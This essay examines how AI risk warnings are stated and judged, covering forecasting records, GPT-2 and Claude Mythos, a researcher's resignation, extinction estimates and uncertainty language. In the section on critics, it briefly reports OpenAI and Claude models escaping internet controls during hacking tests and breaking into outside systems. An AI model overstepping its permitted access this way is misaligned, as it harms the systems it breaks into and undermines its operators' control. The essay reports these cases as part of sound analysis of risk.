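The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust their figure less, but it does not support any particular higher figure, because an AI system can win a maths medal without being able or inclined to kill people.

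Progress has since sped up. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but progress was clearly faster than the old trend predicted.

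That month METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If so, the people who held most of the evidence warned too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), treats this kind of surprise as a danger in itself, because safety measures fall behind when abilities arrive sooner than experts expect.

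### The cost of saying that AI can't do things

Researchers who dislike hype can also mislead people by playing AI down. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects examples from research on language software. In 2017, for example, two researchers showed that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool the best reading-comprehension systems of the time. Scholars were still citing the result years later as a fact about "current" systems, although by 2019 newer models had roughly halved the error rate.

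Bowman then randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None had examined a model released after the summer of 2019. The delay mattered because a popular 2018 model did slightly worse than chance on a test of common-sense reasoning, while a newer one scored 96%. Anyone who read about the newest models' successes and the old models' failures would have got a confusing picture.

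Some researchers stress AI's weaknesses in the hope of discouraging companies from using it harmfully. Bowman, who later joined Anthropic, thinks this can backfire. Suppose a firm uses software to screen job applicants and can see that it saves time. If a researcher tells the firm that the software doesn't work, the firm will stop trusting her and may ignore her when she correctly says that the software discriminates against women. Understating AI's abilities also leaves governments less prepared for dangers that exist only because the technology works.

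The argument is persuasive, though it rests on examples and Bowman did not measure anyone's trust. It applies to safety advocates as much as to sceptics, because users can partly check both claims that a model is dangerous and claims that it is useless.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The misuse warning that people mention most often was about GPT-2, a model that now seems feeble. It could continue almost any passage of text in plausible English. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

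Newspapers shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and many people remember it that way. The warning about GPT-2 turned out to be a false alarm, but it was reasonable on the evidence of February 2019, because nobody had seen such a model before and the precaution was only a nine-month delay. The delay may not have protected anyone, since two computer scientists had built and published their own copy by August.

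The wider worry about AI-generated fakes held up better. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) scorns extinction warnings but lists fraud and political deepfakes among the dangers that need urgent laws.

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. It wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The decision resembled the handling of GPT-2, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped create. In a BBC article the next month, the linguist Emily Bender described AI companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate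 says* (2026).

Outsiders could test Anthropic's warning about Mythos much better than they could test the warning about GPT-2. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear, so Anthropic's warning was better supported on exploiting flaws than on finding them.

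Later tests removed most of the doubt about where the technology was heading. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. In December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-guarded bank.

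Anthropic's warning about what its model could do proved correct. Nobody can now know whether an open release in April would have led to serious attacks, because access was restricted. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the restriction mostly delayed wider access to these abilities, since other companies' models would have caught up by about November.

### Thresholds that soon looked too low

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter gave no date or probability for any disaster, and it did not claim that the next model would cause one. Critics often count proposals for regulation like this one as failed predictions. Companies kept training more powerful systems after the letter, and there followed no disaster on the scale of the worst outcomes it described.

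Other proposals set a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, put models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. It wanted outside audits and strict security for these models, and a halt to any that developers could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit that summer for anyone to download. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower limit.

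Such limits go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a limit set at ten times the largest existing model lasts about a year and a half.

A low threshold can still be sensible if the rule attached to it is cheap. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, a $1 million audit is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in ten million. Withdrawing a whole class of models, at a cost of $100 billion, would have to lower it by more than one in a hundred. Demanding that companies delete their models therefore implies a much higher estimate of the risk than proposing an audit does. The Future Society's proposal included both cheap and expensive measures, and the expensive ones were hard to justify for the weakest models it covered.

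### The search for failed predictions

In a January 2025 essay, a writer who shares the advocates' fears examined whether they had really raised false alarms, starting with earlier technologies. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear badly hung electric wires, but the writer found no credible expert who had expected either invention to end the world.

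The essay then examined several published accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. Finally, the writer asked people on Twitter for examples. The replies included GPT-2, The Future Society's threshold and an unverified claim that the protest group StopAI had demanded the deletion of every model above 10²³ operations. None was a dated prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false.

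The method was weak, as the writer admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the person asking. The method also missed at least one old example. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. This is the kind of forecast the writer was looking for, although Yudkowsky was about twenty, was warning mainly about nanotechnology rather than AI, and has since disowned his early writing.

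The essay's standard was also stricter than the public's, since people can lose trust in a movement whose tone is always alarming even if no sentence is strictly false. In the comments, a researcher who had helped run an experiment on deception by a language model complained that a popular account of it implied the model had tried to escape in the real world. Another commenter thought the account was a fair summary.

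Most of the best-known warnings about extinction from AI could not yet have been proved wrong. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". It included no date or probability. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can fairly call his forecast a failure before 2043.

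To their credit, the writer set a deadline, saying that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appears within ten years at most, it will be fair to conclude that the safety community has cried wolf.

### A resignation and a number

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake, and said that researchers carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

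Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026).

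Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance from Amodei that things go "really, really badly", an outcome that could include disasters most people survive. Hubinger's statement was clearer than most because he named both the event and the period. If humanity is still alive in September 2036, that will count only slightly against his estimate, because he gave that outcome a chance of up to 90%.

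Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two other resignation posts. A very similar one by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic drew about a million in two days in February 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about pacing development, with much less effect.

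Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were more willing to listen because they had turned against data centres that year, and that an availability cascade, the process Kuran and Sunstein described, may explain the rest of the attention. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was more credible than Leike or Sharma.

Coxon also claimed that executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. James Hansen had made a similar claim about glaciologists. If Coxon is right, the industry's public statements have been milder than its executives' own beliefs warrant, though this shows only what they believe, not how large the risk is.

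### Where the critics disagree

Several critics accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career. Marcus thought him a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, but did not think that working at one made anyone an expert on wars or on how a species might go extinct.

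Ball objected that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air" and that journalists hardly asked where it came from. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) describes a BBC interview in which Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only "Wow". In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold argued that the public takes a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

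Gold is right about how people hear the number. Dropping it wouldn't remove the judgment behind it, however, and listeners would have to guess the probability. Hubinger's post is more open to criticism for having no reasoning attached. (How such estimates might be worded better is a separate problem.)

A breakdown would have shown where the disagreement lies. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that people lose control of it, and a 40% chance that everyone then dies:

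0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

These figures are invented, but multiplied together they give Hubinger's 10%. Marcus mainly disputes the last one. He expects superintelligence eventually, but has never seen a sophisticated account of how it would get from wanting power to killing every human being. If the last figure were 2% instead of 40%, the overall probability would fall to 0.5%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that September, also treated the steps separately. He wrote that without better alignment he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

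Marcus's doubts about the last step are reasonable, since the published scenarios are speculative. But his doubts do little to reassure anyone who would also mind humanity permanently losing control, or most people dying.

The critics also disputed what recent accidents showed. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon cited the incident as one reason for speaking out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, blamed OpenAI's poor security, because engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet.

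In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" and suggested better security as an attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about existing defences, saying that a motivated group of 10,000 cooperating AI agents would eventually find a way in.

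In July, Anthropic described three similar break-ins by its Claude models mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both accounts can be true, because operational failures can explain how the models got in but not why they tried. The break-ins support the narrower warning that AI agents will sometimes go beyond what their operators intended. They are weak evidence about extinction, because the doubtful steps in that calculation come later.

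AI researchers also worry less about extinction than the news coverage implied. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which existential risk was not among researchers' ten most common concerns, and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. Yet when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Both results can be true, since someone can think a disaster 5% likely and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

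### Is fear a sales pitch?

The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". Investors want to hear that the technology they have paid for is powerful, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, for either a blunder or calculated marketing. The newsletter Interconnects attributed the episode's reach partly to the fact that "fear sells".

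This account of motives fits Coxon and Hubinger badly. Coxon quit his job and left the industry. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem, a message that Hall says no public relations team would have approved. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave similar warnings in 2014, before Anthropic existed. METR also found that Anthropic's risk report understated its acceleration, which counts against the idea that the company exaggerates its technology at every opportunity.

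Industries with dangerous products have usually played down the risks. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes were harmful. The January 2025 essay cites Thomas Edison, who campaigned to frighten people about his rival's alternating current while insisting that his own direct current was safe.

But Serazio allows that a warning can help sales without anyone intending it. Marcus complains that every time campaigners "scream that AI is going to kill us all", investors put in billions more, and that the warnings have therefore strengthened the companies they were about. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, in the largest share offering on record, according to the Associated Press. So the September warnings did not scare investors away, but nobody can tell how much the company would have raised without them.

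The charge is most useful as a reason to ask for evidence. Companies can let outsiders check warnings about what a model can do, as the later tests of hacking ability showed, but they don't always make this easy. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic's acceleration, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take it on trust.

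### Concern about AI and trust in those who warn

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More of them worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published earlier that month, found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

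Much of this concern came before Coxon's post. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*), but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life got nearly the same answers in September as in March. Many people seem to accept the warning when polled but give it little weight when they vote.

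Politics has begun to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of Americans who are concerned about that outcome:

| | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap between the parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Failed predictions can hardly explain this gap, since none of the well-known extinction estimates has reached its date. The gap is much smaller than the one over climate scientists, and senators as different as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders reacted to Coxon's post with alarm.

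People can be concerned about a danger without trusting those who describe it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. For some of them, distrust of the companies may be a reason for the concern.

Independent researchers seem to do better. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, although one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 pause letter, so its survey needs confirmation from someone with less at stake. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that Americans were not polarised about AI itself, but that trust in scientists to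 keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

Hubinger belongs to both groups because he is a safety researcher at an AI company. A listener who trusts researchers but not companies has to decide whether to treat what he says as coming from a researcher or from a company.

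## Ways for AI safety researchers to state uncertain risks together

People who warn of a flood can gain credibility when the flood comes, but a group that predicts human extinction can only lose credibility, because nobody would be left to credit the group if it were right. Researchers can build a good record only by also predicting nearer events, and that record will help listeners judge the extinction warning only if those events are relevant to it.

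Events that would greatly change estimates of AI risk are hard to find. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters what would change their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, had only about 6% of the value of knowing whether extinction would happen by 2100.

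Discussion may not bring people who already disagree about AI risk much closer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 forecasters who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found should narrow that gap by about one percentage point. The sceptics mostly wanted to see AI do something dangerous, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment, so a joint statement meant to persuade both needs predictions of both kinds.

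### Five estimates and how to combine them

Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, and their answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. They could publish any of these:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| A statement all five can sign | "At least 1%" |
| The median, or middle estimate | 5% |
| The mean | (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 40) ÷ 5 = 11.6% |
| The full list | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% |

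"At least 1%" fits everyone's view, but the least worried person sets the number, much as agreement among experts held down the IPCC's sea-level range. The mean depends heavily on the most worried person. If that person moved from 40% to 80%, the mean would rise to 19.6% while the median would stay at 5%. If they left the group, the mean would fall to 4.5%.

The choice of figure can decide what a reader does. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs 8% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the risk is 11.6% but not if it is 5%. A reader who thinks the five researchers are equally likely to be right should use the mean. One who has reason to doubt the fifth should not, but would need the full list to know that. The list takes one line and also shows that four of the five estimates are at or below 10%.

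Answers in real surveys are skewed in the same way. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the extinction question with a median answer of 5% had a mean answer of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

### One sentence or many numbers

All five researchers could have signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can still think reducing that risk should be a global priority. That made it easy to collect hundreds of signatures. They are good evidence that many prominent people take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely those people think extinction is.

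Experts can agree on a general statement while disagreeing about a lot beneath it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, yet a campaigner could quote either result.

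Advocates also use signatures to support proposals that the signatories never saw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as part of a "broad consensus" in its case for a treaty, but someone can sign a sentence about priorities and still oppose the treaty. The paper also cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and the rest saw a smaller chance.

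Publishing individual estimates gives readers much more to go on, provided they know who answered and what the question was. The medians below all come from people thinking about disaster from AI:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Almost the same | 40% to 60% |
| Worried forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
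| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, which probably explains much of its high figure. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its regular panel in May and June 2026.

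Small differences in how risks are defined can lead to very different headlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these give about a 16% chance by 2031, even though the event could be far smaller. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because the 18 risks overlap and some, such as inequality, cause losses without any single event, but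 readers couldn't tell this from the headlines alone.

Some critics think surveys like these should not exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the 2023 survey and regretted it, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that its scenarios left unclear what the AI could do and when. Katja Grace, who has run the survey four times since 2016, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but it is a better reason to add questions about mechanisms and dates than to end the surveys.

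### Words that stand for numbers

The IPCC's fixed scale lets hundreds of scientists use the same words for the same probabilities, but readers interpret those words in their own ways. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the phrases on samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. In every country, people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

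For climate findings that are "very likely", this makes readers less sure than they should be. But if AI researchers described a small chance of extinction as "very unlikely", many readers would think the risk was larger than the researchers meant, and the researchers would have over-warned by accident. The IPCC's categories are also too wide for describing such risks. "Unlikely" covers everything below 33%, so it fits the estimates of four of the five researchers, even though one of those estimates is ten times another.

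Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers are printed beside them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports. Agreement between readers' interpretations and the official ranges was 32% with words alone and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to a table of definitions made little difference, and in the earlier climate study people had opened such a table only one time in eight. Numbers may also protect forecasters from blame. *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?* (2021) cites a study in which people were less likely to blame someone for a failed forecast if it was given in numbers, although Collins and Mandel's results were more mixed.

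Different organisations also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% to American intelligence analysts but under 10% to the IPCC. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) recommended changing the IPCC's definitions to match ordinary usage, removing the overlaps between them, and always printing a numerical range. AI researchers have no existing scale to preserve, so they could start with numbers.

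The philosopher Corey Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods using two incompatible kinds of statistics, and concludes that its likelihood terms express only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no statistical method behind them, so using the IPCC's vocabulary might make them seem better supported than they are.

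### Standing assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The writers had full discretion over the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

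They can therefore report a disagreement without finding a range that everyone accepts. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the 2026 edition cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI. This is accurate, but a list of estimates would show a minister how widely they vary. The new edition does use forecasts and scenarios more than the first.

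The International AI Safety Report centers on an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and his colleagues recommend no policy and leave readers to weigh these risks.

An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. In February the *International AI Safety Report* stated that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November METR was measuring task lengths of up to 27 hours, although on different tasks and with a success rate of only 50%. The report's team publishes shorter updates between editions, such as the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), and these probably matter more for AI than they would for sea level.

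In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a broader assessment, its *Preliminary Report*, whose central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's abilities. The panel will also report annually. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, is one of the panel's two chairs, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them. Bengio says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Almost any expert could agree with that sentence, because it would be true whether the chance were 50% or one in a million.

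### Confident or hedged

Some campaigners think this much care is a mistake. They argue that politicians rarely act urgently on hedged language, and that only technical people punish a speaker for sounding too sure. In their view, voters and ministers matter more at this stage and expect plain speech. Research discussed in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* partly supports them, because it found that listeners tend to take confidence as a sign of expertise. They can also point to the huge audience for Jacob Coxon's blunt resignation post, although similar posts had drawn far less attention.

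In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on existential risk, told others on his side that their warnings might have succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty. If so, people in 2028 would remember the alarm of 2023 as a bit silly, just as the world entered the most dangerous period and needed political leaders to act together. He wanted researchers to say clearly that they didn't know when such AI would arrive, and that it might well take over a decade. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who worry about AI's present harms, because those researchers might end up looking right.

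The strongest evidence for his fear comes from outside AI. Consumers as well as computer professionals decided that Y2K had been mostly hype, so specialists are not the only people who turn against a warning that seems to have failed. The research on confidence also counts against the campaigners in the long run, because confident speakers lose their advantage once listeners can check their claims. Nobody would be left to confirm that extinction had happened, but anyone can see when a predicted date has passed without it.

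Several people replied to Ó hÉigeartaigh that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the public would hardly dismiss the subject. He called this a strong counter-argument. They have mostly been right so far, and most Americans were concerned about AI by September 2026. But he was assuming slow progress, and progress has been fast, so his prediction has not really been tested.

The dispute over hedging is smaller than it looks, because a person can be sure of the advice and unsure of the event. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing this year can say "close the bridge" without hedging. Kerr and colleagues found that vaguely mentioning uncertainty reduced trust in a figure more than giving a numerical range did. Campaigners are also right to dislike "some experts believe there may be risks". A researcher who believes the risk is one in ten can say "One in ten, and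 that is far too high", which states both the uncertainty and the judgment clearly.

### Rewriting a bare claim

Take the claim that there is "a 10% chance of extinction within ten years". It doesn't tell the listener whether anything could change the number, where it came from, whether others agree, or what would count against it before 2036. The researcher from the earlier example who said 10% could write this instead:

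> If AI companies keep improving their models at about the 2026 rate, and no government makes them show that a model is safe before they train it, I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036. This is my judgment, with no statistical model behind it. I put the chance of superintelligence by then at 50%, the chance that people then lose control of it at 50%, and the chance that everyone then dies at 40%. I work on alignment at an AI company. Four colleagues gave me estimates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. I think there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 a developer will have to disable a costly model because it tried to seize money or computers. I will raise my estimate to about 18% if that happens and lower it to about 8% if it doesn't.

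The conditions attached to a risk estimate can matter more than the overall number. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If a forecast for 2036 assumes no government safety requirement and a government then imposes one, the forecast no longer applies, and nobody can fairly say it failed if the predicted harm hasn't happened by then.

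The promised changes have to fit the starting number:

0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%

If a researcher puts a risk at 10% and would raise that to 20% after a bad event but keep it at 10% otherwise, the current estimate is too low. With a 20% chance of the bad event, the weighted average of the two later estimates is 12%, so the estimate should already be 12%. This check helps correct researchers who treat every development as a reason for more alarm.

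The event is adapted from a question in *Conditional Trees*. The experts in that study thought it would make extinction more likely, but a reader objected that a scare might reduce the danger by pushing governments to act. Both effects are plausible, and a researcher who says in advance whether the event would raise or lower their risk estimate can't choose the convenient interpretation later.

A full statement of the risk is too long for television, but a researcher can say "About one in ten by 2036 if we carry on like this, though my colleagues say anything from 1% to 40%" in about ten seconds.

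### Practices that researchers have tested

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun scoring the 2022 tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 questions with known answers. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by roughly one standard deviation, which is good support for asking many people. However, the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that every trend would continue.

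Unfortunately, forecasters' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk. A good short-term record is a reason to trust someone's next short-term forecast, but so far it helps little in choosing between extinction estimates of 0.1% and 20%. More questions resolve in 2030, and some of them are more closely related to the danger.

Scoring a group's forecasts can show where it tends to go wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four tests but 20 percentage points too low on the hacking test, the one that matters most for misuse.

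Experts can disagree widely on a single forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. If that resolves the question as yes, a forecaster at 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one at 30% gets 0.49, where lower is better. One result can't show who forecasts better, but results on dozens of questions could.

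Asking the same people again also helps, because readers can see how the group's views have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's first repeat of a question from 2025. Open letters can't show such changes, because signatories rarely remove their names.

### Practices that rest on argument

Researchers could publish their forecasts separately from their policy proposals, as Jeffrey's argument about the vaccine suggests. Under the cost-loss rule, all five estimates justify any precaution that costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent, such as a cheap audit, so the group can propose one jointly by stating only that the risk is "at least 1%". Only the highest estimate justifies a precaution that costs 20% of the loss. If the group publishes a single document that combines the forecast with an expensive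 treaty, the other four researchers must either sign something they don't believe or stay out, and readers lose their estimates. The Safety Report already separates forecasts from proposals, but nobody seems to have measured whether readers trust it more for that reason.

Researchers also have reason to correct allies who exaggerate. People trusted doctors in general a little less after reading about one doctor's mistake, so one researcher's exaggeration may reduce trust in the others. If a campaigner announces that "experts" expect a 10% chance of extinction, a colleague can reply that the median estimate in a large survey was 5%, for one wording of a question about a broader outcome. Opponents will sometimes quote the correction, as tobacco companies quoted careful scientists' caveats. A group that also corrects people who understate the danger will look less like it is retreating. No experiment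 has tested whether audiences reward these corrections, and whoever speaks up bears the social consequences.

Outside review has more evidence behind it, though only from individual cases. The Safety Report's reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as civil society groups. Its senior advisers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions about superintelligence. Its writers decided which comments to accept.

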